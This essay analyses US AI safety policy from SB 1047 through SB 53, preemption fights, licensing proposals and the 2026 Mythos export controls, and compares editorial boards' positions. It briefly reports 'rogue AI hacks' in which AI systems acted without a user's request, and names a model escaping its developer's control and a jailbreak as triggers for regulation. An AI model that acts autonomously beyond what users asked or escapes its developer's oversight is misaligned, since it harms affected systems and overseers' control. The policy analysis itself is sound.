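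Rules about use work well for hospitals, banks and utilities, which have lawyers and can lose their licences, but they work badly for the harms that SB 1047 named. Most of those harms involve either a criminal user or no user at all, which leaves the developer as the last law-abiding party able to act.

AEI, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, defended the veto by comparing the bill to penalising carmakers for accidents involving their vehicles. The comparison supports AEI's case less than it seems to, because carmakers are liable for defective brakes, though not for every crash, and must test their cars before selling them. Similarly, under SB 1047, a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have broken its duty of care merely because someone misused its model, and the bill excluded harms to which the model had not materially contributed.

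The board's complaint about vagueness is partly right. Nobody could have said in 2024 what "reasonable care" required of a company training a frontier model, and the clause about other harms "of comparable severity" invited lawsuits. But the thresholds and deadlines were precise, and some of the vagueness was deliberate. If legislators had specified the tests in statute, they would have had to amend them with every new generation of models, so they asked each company to write its own protocol and follow it.

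Omaar, writing for the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, thought the board was too optimistic. She argued that legislators did not know how harms from AI would arise in practice, and that no amount of redrafting could make up for that. The Center thought the bill needed no reworking and that lawmakers should pass it quickly. Omaar's argument is a strong objection to detailed safety standards, but a weak one to the parts of SB 1047 that would have reduced legislators' ignorance, such as the incident reports, test records and audits. Anyone persuaded by it has a reason to support a law made up mostly of those parts, and California passed something like that a year later.

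### The other three boards

Searches turned up no editorial on SB 1047 from The Wall Street Journal's board, Bloomberg Opinion or The Economist. Boards elsewhere did take sides. *Why California should lead on AI regulation*, an August 2024 editorial in the Los Angeles Times, a general daily, backed the bill, arguing that Congress had stalled. The Center for AI Policy later made the same argument to the Financial Times.

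The Economist's leader of that month comes closest to a verdict, since its complaint that existential risk was too hard to quantify is an objection to the aim. But SB 1047 did not mention extinction. The smallest harm it classed as critical was a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage, and insurers price events of that size. A reader could accept everything in the leader and still support the bill. The bill's yearly audits also resembled the inspections The Economist had asked for in 2023.

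Bloomberg's objections to the 2023 pause letter suggest that it would have disliked SB 1047's method, though less after amendments in August 2024 removed the proposed regulator and lowered the legal standard to reasonable care. Its article on the pause doesn't indicate whether it thought California or the federal government should act.

The Journal's position can only be inferred from its creed, which suggests opposition but not the grounds for it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Californians favoured SB 1047 by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on together.

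### Disclosure in place of liability

Wiener tried again in January 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and Newsom signed it that September. The law requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that explain how they assess catastrophic risks and use national and international standards. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise safety concerns.

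SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's shutdown duty, compulsory audits and ban on unreasonably risky releases. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had traded away safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that California law sets no standard that a frontier model must meet before release. SB 1047 would have made it illegal for a company to release a model that it had reason to think too dangerous, whereas SB 53 requires the company to describe how it manages the danger and lets it decide whether to release the model.

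A supporter of SB 1047 who writes the newsletter thezvi said the vetoed bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, "tell us what it is and then follow it". This understated what SB 1047 required, but it fairly describes SB 53.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, sponsored by state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois has since passed its own law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting are the main elements in all three states. Developers still face three separate laws, but because the laws are similar, they are less of a nuisance than the patchwork of state rules that opponents of SB 1047 had predicted.

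A search found no Journal editorial on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and it is not yet established whether the other three boards judged either law. Their earlier positions give some reason to expect that they would judge these laws more kindly than SB 1047. Bloomberg's editors had asked lawmakers in 2023 to require transparency from AI companies, and SB 53 requires little else. The Economist had wanted disclosure and inspections as a first step, and SB 53 provides the disclosure. The Financial Times board had complained of vague rules. It might have found it easier to understand a duty to publish a document than a duty of reasonable care, though it would presumably still have preferred the duty in a federal statute (discussed in "One federal rule book in place of state laws").

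Disclosure laws are weak because companies write the disclosures. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework only as far as the company reveals that conduct, and a company can easily comply with a framework that promises little. SB 1047 addressed this by requiring outside audits. California has since created a class of state-approved auditors, but Moses notes that developers don't have to hire one.

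SB 53's reporting duties were also narrower than its sponsor, Wiener, wanted. By September 2026, AI systems had carried out what Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, called the first rogue AI hacks, including one involving OpenAI. SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and Wiener called settling for a narrower law a mistake. SB 1047 could have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted without a user's request, but only if the episode had demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

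On 18 September 2026, nine days after Pho's article appeared, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up the new audit laws and recommend further measures. He asked them to consider mandatory independent verification, auditors inside the companies, wider incident reporting and kill switches. Almost two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits and a way to shut models down.

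## One federal rule book in place of state laws

In 2024 the Financial Times editorial board said it would rather have AI safety rules from Congress than from California. Many people in Washington agreed, but some wanted to remove the state rules before writing federal ones, or without writing any.

### How preemption works

Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Some federal rules set a floor, such as the federal minimum wage, which states may exceed. Others set a ceiling, which stops states from imposing stricter requirements, so companies have a single standard to meet across the country.

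Unlike a federal ceiling, a moratorium on state laws may include no federal rule, which is why AI Frontiers, a policy publication, called the version that Congress debated in 2025 "a prohibition, not preemption". If a federal ceiling copied California's SB 53, an AI developer would still have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Under a moratorium with no federal rule, it would be subject only to general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, which mostly apply after someone has been harmed.

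Both sides cite precedents. The Carnegie Endowment studied a century of federal decisions about new technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food, and found that Congress had often preempted state laws to stop them from fragmenting a national industry. R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* cites airlines, telecoms and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. AI Frontiers replies that the 1998 act was a three-year ban on certain taxes, whereas the AI moratorium would have covered a whole field of regulation. The airline precedent is also weaker than it looks, because a federal agency went on regulating safety after Congress stopped states from regulating fares and routes in 1978.

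### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) supported the moratorium, arguing that states could still apply their privacy, consumer-protection and fraud laws to AI companies, and that investors would know no new AI-specific state rules were coming. AEI also expected the moratorium to put pressure on Congress, because lawmakers could no longer use state activity as an excuse to avoid difficult decisions. It thought ten years was probably too long and would have accepted five.

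The claim about pressure is doubtful. Much of the industry's interest in a federal law comes from its dislike of state laws, and a moratorium on them would have removed that motive, so a company that wanted no regulation could have waited.

According to the legal research group LawAI, the measure's supporters in the Senate softened it by renaming it a "temporary pause", exempting generally applicable laws, shortening it to five years and tying it to new federal money for broadband. Then Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support for a compromise, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The measure had come closer to passing than that vote suggests, and the Carnegie Endowment wrote at the time of its "near-enactment". Catastrophic risk does not seem to have been Blackburn's main concern. The full title of her office's *On AI, Congress Just Provided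 a Huge Win* (2025) names the winners as children, creators and conservatives.

### Bloomberg's single rule book

Supporters tried again that autumn. Senator Ted Cruz said the idea was "not at all dead", and President Trump and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, endorsed it. Scalise planned to put a version in the annual defence bill, but Tech Policy Press' *The preemption fight goes far beyond AI* reports that the plan lacked support in the Senate and among the bill's drafters.

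During this second attempt, on 4 December, Bloomberg's editors published *AI Companies Should Have a Single Rule Book to Follow* (2025). They began with the industry's success, writing that AI had attracted about $150 billion in private investment as of the previous year and that Goldman Sachs estimated generative AI could add $7 trillion to the world economy over a decade. They then asked whether it was wise to have 50 statehouses regulate AI. State lawmakers had introduced some 600 AI bills in 2024, they wrote, and more in 2025. The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank, puts the 2025 total at over 1,000.

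The opening figures measure what regulation might endanger, but they don't measure the cost of complying with it. They can even support the other side, since the industry was thriving after a year in which states had introduced 600 bills. To show that state laws are expensive, an editor would need to count the laws that passed and find out who they apply to.

In the headline, Bloomberg's editors call for a national set of rules, which is more than the moratorium offered. They don't specify there what the rules should contain, so a federal law on deepfakes and privacy would qualify. The editorial's opening presents fifty regulators as the danger and doesn't mention catastrophic risk. Neither the headline nor the opening makes preemption conditional on a federal safety standard. In its 2023 editorial on the pause, the board asked lawmakers to require transparency from AI companies, so to be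 consistent it would want the federal rules to include at least a disclosure duty.

Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee soon took a harsher view of preemption. After Trump acted against the state laws by executive order, Lee wrote that the president was putting "Silicon Valley First". The Week's *Trump vs. states* summarises the column, in which Lee argued that technology billionaires were counting on "paralysis at the federal level" to spare them any regulation. Lee was not speaking for the editorial board, and his view is compatible with the editorial's headline, because someone can want a single federal rule book and still object to scrapping state laws before Congress has written it.

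Searches turned up no editorial by The Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times or The Economist on the moratorium, the order or the federal bills of 2026, so none of them is on record about whether preemption should depend on a federal safety standard. Their earlier statements allow some guesses. The Financial Times board told lawmakers in 2024 to rework California's bill in the meantime, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on state action. The Economist held in 2023 that AI would need new rules, so it probably would have disliked a ban that left AI with none. The Journal's creed is as good a reason to dislike federal rules as state ones, so it might prefer a moratorium with no federal standard attached.

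### The executive order

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025, a day after the House passed the defence bill without a moratorium. The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington state, noted that Congress had already twice declined to preempt state AI laws. The order, quoted in ITPro's *Trump's AI executive order could leave US in a 'regulatory vacuum'*, calls for "a minimally burdensome national standard" and sets up a task force to challenge state laws in court. It also threatens to withhold federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers too onerous.

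A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and money. The lawsuits may fail. Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University, argued that federal agencies cannot challenge lawfully enacted state rules without an explicit mandate from Congress, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*. The order also made some concessions. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* found that it emphasized working with Congress more than a leaked draft had, and that it said the administration would not seek to preempt state laws on children's safety.

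The order asks for a national standard without creating one, and some of its supporters preferred it that way. In *Trump's AI order*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, worries about a Federal Communications Commission proceeding to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models. It fears that a later progressive administration could use such a standard to control what the models produce. People who hold this view want preemption because they want no rule book, so an editorial can favour preemption without favouring a federal safety law.

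Six months after the order, Levy (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were legislating more, though with narrower bills than those governors had earlier vetoed or derailed.

### The federal bills of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* is a guest essay defending the draft. Its title is close to that of Bloomberg's editorial, but it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect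 the publisher's opinion.

In July Obernolte introduced the part on frontier models separately as the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary with the size of the developer. It would override state laws on frontier AI but replace them with federal standards, and its audits go beyond what SB 53 requires. Of the federal proposals, it comes closest to offering a safety standard in exchange for preemption. The bill made slow progress. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

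Anthropic was meanwhile circulating a confidential draft of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the draft's terms. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion of damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to make its case to a federal court. Outside evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

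The draft would preempt state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. It would therefore override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, much as the FRONTIER Act would. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought this would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

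Hashim also objected that the federal government would have too little power. Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would impose standards on them. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer and its users. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim did find improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security and the risks of automating AI research.

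Requiring the government to go to court protects a company from an official who wants to punish it for unrelated reasons, and Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch". Requiring an "imminent" threat is harder to defend, because a model that could teach thousands of strangers to make a pathogen may be dangerous on the day of its release even if nobody knows of a planned attack. SB 1047 would have let California go to court without waiting for such a threat.

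An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After days of criticism, the company conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, writing that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and leave states free to do more in most areas. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) notes that this puts Amodei directly at odds with the administration.

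The draft shows that the strength of a federal standard matters, as well as its existence. An editorial board could insist on a federal safety rule in return for preemption, get the one in this draft, and end up with less protection than the states had provided.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, but a bill will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees divided government as an opening for light regulation that both sides could accept. It could also mean another year without a federal law.

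### What differing state laws cost

The number of AI bills introduced in the states is a poor measure of how many become law. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted roughly 100 measures adopted or enacted in 2025, which the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* cites as evidence of excess. Legislators introduced more than 1,000 bills, so about one in ten passed. In the 2026 session, the Free State Foundation found 188 bills on deepfakes alone, in 38 states.

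Few of these laws govern how developers build models. In *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, Lichfield (2025) looked through the conference's database and found that most limited how people use AI. New Hampshire and Alabama had banned deepfakes in political campaigns, and Illinois had stopped employers from using AI hiring tools to infer an applicant's race from a postal code. Lichfield compares such laws to speed limits, which do not regulate what carmakers build. In September 2025, the Carnegie Endowment similarly found only a few states debating rules for developers, mostly about transparency, and one outlier, Colorado, with extensive developer requirements. Colorado has since cut back its audit mandates.

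AEI found that the three state frontier laws share their main elements, so a developer can meet them together. It can send New York the same safety framework it publishes for California. Complying with overlapping laws costs roughly as much as complying with the strictest one, plus some extra paperwork. Fifty laws would cost far more if they contradicted each other, but these three do not appear to. The European Union's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any state law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, so a company that sells there already has heavier duties to meet.

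The cost argument is much stronger for small firms and for laws on how AI is used. According to the Washington Examiner article, companies must either build the most restrictive state's rules into every product or sell different versions in different states. A start-up that screens job applicants across the country may well face that choice, with fewer lawyers than Google. AEI cites privacy law as a warning. By 2025, 19 states had their own privacy laws, and an executive at a large technology company told AEI's author that the firm could be legally "defensible" but perhaps never "technically compliant". Frontier laws apply to a handful of the industry's richest companies, so hardship for small firms is a weak reason to preempt those laws.

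The state laws may diverge in future. If California adopts the measures that Newsom asked for in September 2026 and other states require different audits or kill switches, developers could face conflicting requirements. That is a reasonable argument for writing a federal standard soon, but it does not support banning state laws while Congress decides.

One of the two main reasons supporters give for letting states continue to act is that Congress may not. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, from the New York State Senate, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports says Congress "has long abdicated its responsibility" to deal with new harms to consumers, and that the moratorium would have stopped states from doing so instead. Since then, three states have passed frontier laws and Congress has passed none, which supports Gedye's argument.

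The other reason is that states can learn from each other. CSIS calls the states test beds, and notes that the strictest frontier bills failed while more moderate ones became law. Lichfield welcomes 50 state experiments in regulating how AI is used, but sees a case for a narrow moratorium on laws that constrain developers. The Carnegie Endowment also thinks the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development, though it sees some value in state experiments in the near term.

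Letting states experiment with AI laws works better for some harms than for others. A bad deepfake law mainly hurts residents of the state that passed it, and that state can copy a better law from its neighbour. But a weak law on frontier models may expose people everywhere, since an engineered virus would spread beyond the state's border. That is a good reason to want a federal law. It is also a reason to keep California's frontier law until there is one, because the companies it binds sell the same models in states that have no such law.

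## Licences for developers and government approval of new models

Most of the safety bills described so far would let a company release a model without prior approval and hold the company responsible afterwards, while a licensing rule would require it to get permission first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed licensing to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, less than two months after the open letter calling for a pause. He wanted a new federal agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, check that licence holders met safety standards, and revoke the licences of those that didn't. He added that the rules should not slow down start-ups or open-source projects.

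The subcommittee's chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law that September. Under their plan, an independent oversight body would license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition. To keep its licence, a company would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. The senators also wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff.

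Congress enacted neither plan. *AI needs regulation, but what kind, and how much?*, an Economist explainer from the summer of 2024, still put America at the head of the countries that relied mostly on self-regulation. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. In June 2026 his company, OpenAI, was waiting for such approval.

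It is not yet established whether any of the four boards judged either 2023 plan directly, but their articles on the pause suggest how far each was from supporting a licence. Bloomberg's editors treated the letter's request for new regulators as a step towards stagnation, so they were unlikely to support an agency that could withdraw a company's right to operate. The Economist placed a dedicated regulator late in a staged plan that began with disclosure and inspections. Under the proposal in the May 2023 article that was probably a Financial Times editorial, advance approval would have been required only in a few life-and-death fields, so GPT-4 would have needed it for use in a hospital but not for general release.

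### Why a company might ask for a licence

Executives seldom ask the government to regulate them, so Altman's listeners had reason to wonder about his motives. One possible motive is regulatory capture, and fixed costs are the simplest way for regulation to keep rivals out. Suppose a licence costs every applicant $10 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork. A company with a budget of $1 billion would spend 1% of it on the licence, while a company with $20 million would spend half and probably give up. The large company may well think $10 million is worth paying to have one less competitor.

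The usual reply is that a threshold can exempt small firms. If the law covers only developers that spend more than $100 million on a training run, as SB 1047 would have done, the $20 million company pays nothing, and it could not have trained a frontier model on that budget anyway. For a developer just above the threshold, the $10 million would be at most a tenth of its training spending. So the fixed-cost argument, which works well against licences for hairdressers, is weak against a licence confined to frontier models.

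A threshold does less to solve two other problems, the first of which is a shortage of independent experts. The officials who write the tests need people who understand the models, and most of those people work for the companies, have worked for them, or hope to work for them. The senators' conflict-of-interest rules were meant to address this.

The other problem is delay. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told The Economist that laboratories tend to recover the cost of training a model in its first few months on sale, while it is ahead of its competitors. His comments appeared in *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*, a news article rather than a leader. If a laboratory had a four-month lead (again an invented number), a 30-day review would use up about a quarter of it and a 90-day review about three quarters. If all American laboratories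 faced the same review, they would lose ground only to competitors outside the scheme.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", and an opinion article in the Washington Examiner quotes him with approval. The charge is nearly impossible to test, because a company that sincerely fears its own product and one that wants to hobble its rivals will both ask for rules. Readers can learn more from the details of the rules the company asks for, such as whether they exempt small developers, who writes the tests, and who is allowed to see those tests.

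### From Mythos to the June controls

In 2026 Washington gained something close to a licensing system without passing a law. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. It gave about 50 large computing, software and finance firms access so they could repair their own systems, according to The Economist's *America wakes up to AI's dangerous power* (2026), and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, summoned the biggest banks for urgent talks.

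Trump's administration came to office promising to leave AI companies alone. By 4 May it was considering a government review of new models, according to a New York Times report cited in Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing* (2026). The next day, Axios wrote in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) that the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper".

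Officials soon scaled the plan back, drafting an executive order under which companies could volunteer a model for testing 90 days before its release. Frazier and a co-author, writing in Lawfare, called the vetting provision "conspicuously hands-off". Trump still called off the signing hours before the ceremony because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days, reportedly after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

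JURIST reports in *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* that, under the signed order, officials would develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and use it to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government early access. The White House insisted that nothing in the order created "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement".

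Ten days later the Commerce Department shut down two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 with strict safeguards against biological and cyber misuse, and described it as similar in capability to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was the same model without those safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to a few trusted organisations (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #75*). On 12 June Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority for the order was plausible and the facts were unclear.

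American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so an order about foreigners could affect a product sold domestically. Anthropic could not reliably tell its foreign users from the rest, and the order also covered its own foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone. A claim that somebody had "jailbroken" the model, or tricked it into doing something harmful, prompted the order.

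Critics quickly called this licensing. In *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Kahn (2026) wrote that the United States now had a licensing regime for frontier AI but did not want to admit it. In *Leviathan Waking*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball complained that the government had given him "no actual policy to criticize".

On 26 June OpenAI said that only a handful of "trusted partners" would get its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly warned Altman by telephone not to release it without approval. OpenAI then reportedly submitted a list of companies it wanted to supply, and officials removed some located abroad. Also on 26 June, the government let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with about 100 American firms and institutions. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, got access to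 Sol but not to Mythos 5.

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) quotes Lutnick's account of the terms, under which Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for releasing future models, and report malicious activity. Officials had attached conditions to a permission, as a licensing authority would, but no statute listed the conditions and no court had reviewed them.

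In August, companies agreed to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, which made the system slightly more orderly but no more open. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers. Much of the industry does not know the thresholds or who the "trusted partners" are, and smaller laboratories have complained.

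Small laboratories that cannot read the rules and software companies left off the partner list have a better case than the firm with the $20 million budget. The laboratories cannot plan to stay under the threshold, and the software companies may have to compete with companies on the list. The effect can resemble regulatory capture even if nobody intended it.

The three leading American laboratories said they wanted some kind of federal regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI preferred a government agency. Google preferred an industry-funded body, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of its DeepMind laboratory, has proposed a standards body. Only Anthropic wanted the government to be able to veto a release. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving governments "legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments". The draft bill that leaked in October would have limited this power by requiring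 a court hearing and imminent danger.

### The Economist in April

The Economist published a leader on Mythos on 16 April, nine days after Anthropic's announcement and two months before the controls. It wrote in the subtitle that a laissez-faire approach to AI "is no longer politically tenable or strategically wise". This was a considerable step for a paper that wants an excellent reason before a state takes power away from its citizens.

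In 2023 the editors had said that new evidence could justify tighter rules. They later saw such evidence in a model that could find security holes in the software of banks and hospitals. They wrote that regulators had mostly discussed potential risks two years earlier, but that capabilities had since become "alarmingly powerful". They also mentioned biological hazards and industrial-scale scams.

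The editors supported their claims about what is "politically tenable" and what is "strategically wise" with different evidence. The political claim rests on polls showing that seven in ten Americans thought AI would hurt job opportunities, though the editors noted that the public did not yet have good evidence for this. Politicians have to respond to such polls, but they are not evidence about whether Mythos is dangerous. The strategic claim does not depend on polls, because a government that does nothing leaves critical infrastructure vulnerable to whoever next obtains a similar model.

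In the leader, the editors rejected some remedies as impractical. They argued that nationalisation would fail because engineers can change employers and computing power is a commodity. They outlined a two-step scheme instead. First, vetted users would get early access to the most powerful models, as Mythos's first customers had. Then, before a company could sell such a model widely, the government could require certification from industry-led bodies that had tested it for different uses. This would avoid the long process of creating a regulator and make it harder for Chinese laboratories to copy the best American models.

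The editors then said that the scheme they had sketched suffered from "grave problems". They argued that limited release would strengthen the leading companies, slow the spread of AI's benefits and put firms without early access at a disadvantage. They had already noted that it would let model-makers charge a few premium customers higher prices. The rule would give established companies a respectable reason to do so, which is a different route to regulatory capture from the fixed licence fee. The editors also expected immense opportunities for lobbying under an administration they called the most openly corrupt of America's modern political era.

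So the leader endorses intervention but does not fully endorse the only scheme it describes. It also says the scheme could be at most half the solution, because safety "cannot be secured nationally" and would eventually require countries to co-operate, "starting with China".

### The Economist in July

By the start of July the editors had seen the administration use such powers. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* calls the administration's efforts "a mess". The Nightly, an Australian news site, reprinted the article without labelling it a leader, but it tells governments what they should do, as leaders do. It addresses all four questions set out at the start of this reference, though some only partly.

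The editors cited the dangers of hacking, at which Mythos and Sol were already very good, and of advice to bioterrorists, which such models might become able to give. They did not mention loss of control. AI "has not yet caused a calamity, but it might", they wrote, and they found it understandable that the administration wanted rules before one happened. They also warned that restriction could do harm. If regulators held back several generations of Mythos-style advances, the few people with access would gain great power, and the sudden jump in capability when the models were eventually released would "unleash chaos".

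The Economist was willing to accept a delay while new models were evaluated and then released in stages, beginning with trusted institutions. Most customers would get every covered model later than its maker wanted, but the paper did not say how much later. It left elected leaders to decide how much risk to tolerate, which is sound democratic principle but also let the paper avoid choosing. Its position is consistent with approving a model in a week or holding it for four months.

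They backed release approval, run by an industry body and overseen by the government, and pointed to finance and electricity as models. American stockbrokers pay for FINRA, a body that can fine them or bar them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its rules. Another body, NERC, writes reliability standards for the power grid, which become binding once a federal regulator approves them.

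These bodies have power, but NERC got most of its power late. Utilities' standards were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut off about 50 million people, and Congress provided for compulsory ones two years later. The electricity model that the leader recommends is therefore an example of its opening point, that new rules often follow disasters. The leader's first example is the Federal Reserve, which was created after the panic of 1907.

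AI also has far fewer firms than finance. Thousands of brokerages fund FINRA, so no single one can easily control it. A body that drew most of its money and experts from three laboratories, each with a model awaiting approval, would be much easier to capture, and each laboratory would have a motive to find fault with the other two. The Economist would include research groups and foreign testers such as Britain's institute, which would help. It does not discuss who would pay, or what the body should do with a model that fails. It asks how models can be "safely set free", which assumes that all of them eventually can be.

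The editors give two arguments against long restrictions. They call a permanent block "unworkable" because Chinese laboratories are close behind and publish most of their models for anyone to download, and "undesirable" because the models are useful and societies adapt better to gradual change. The second argument supports the conclusion without the first, as the editors evidently intended, since they introduce part of it with the words "Worries about China aside". The first argument alone shows only that a block would stop working after a while, so a block might still be worth having until then.

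The argument about a sudden jump depends on laboratories continuing to improve their models while the public waits. Chatham House's experts support this assumption, noting that clamping down just before release does not slow development. Ball, in The Economist's own news article, feared that companies would hesitate to pay for new data centres if they could serve only "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow". If he is right, a long restriction would also slow the laboratories, and unreleased advances would build up more slowly. Opponents of restriction can argue both that it would lead to a sudden jump and that it would discourage investment, but each argument somewhat weakens the other.

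Hardly anyone in the episode had asked for a permanent block. Anthropic's models were off the market for 18 days. The dispute was over whether the government should be able to hold a model back for weeks or months, on what evidence, and who should decide. The editors agreed that the government should have this power, although their headline would lead most readers to expect the opposite.

### Are the two leaders consistent?

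The Economist's April and July articles, published eleven weeks apart, agree more than their headlines suggest. In both, the paper calls for testing before a wide release, early access for trusted users and a large role for industry bodies, and expresses distrust of the Trump administration. In April it warned that such a scheme would test officials' honesty and competence. By July that warning seemed to have come true, and the paper's advice that politicians should set the goals and then "stand back" was a reasonable response.

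The two articles do differ on the scheme's merits: the April one found "grave problems", while the July one called it "a good start" that needed formalising. None of the problems had gone away, and the July article repeats the complaint about a gulf between those with access and those without. The most charitable reading is that the editors had come to see a time limit as the remedy. On that view, a two-tier economy is tolerable for a few weeks while banks repair their software, but not for years.

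That reading works for hacking. In April the editors asked what would happen if AI defences took a long time to make or proved impossible, but in July they did not return to the question. Staggered release helps only if the defenders finish their work before somebody else publishes an equally capable model, which the editors expected within "months, or a year at most". A software company can often write a patch in days, though a hospital may take much longer to install it. Nobody can vaccinate people against a virus that does not exist yet, and even the fastest vaccine campaigns have taken most of a year after scientists identified the pathogen. A head start of a few months would do very little to stop the bioterrorists mentioned near the top of the July article.

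The April editorial at least pointed to an answer, since an agreement with China could in principle cover the models that Chinese laboratories give away. The July editorial proposes no such agreement. It favours cooperation between America and its allies, but doubts that Trump would give up the power that comes from controlling frontier models. It also advises other countries to build leverage of their own and to make sure that their businesses can switch to non-American models. These are sensible precautions against a capricious ally, but they don't stop anyone from obtaining a dangerous open-weight model. The two editorials are consistent about procedure, but the July one omits the agreement with China that the April one called essential.

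### The Financial Times, Bloomberg and the Journal

The Financial Times board wrote about these events at least three times, and the headlines and one-line summaries are enough to show a position. On 17 April, under "The risks of Mythos are no myth", it said that America was placing too much trust in the industry's ability to police itself. On 27 May it called a White House order on testing frontier models "a significant first step" towards preventing a "Chernobyl moment". On 16 June, four days after the Commerce Department's letter, it described the controls on Anthropic as "capricious" and warned that an opaque approach risked hampering AI development.

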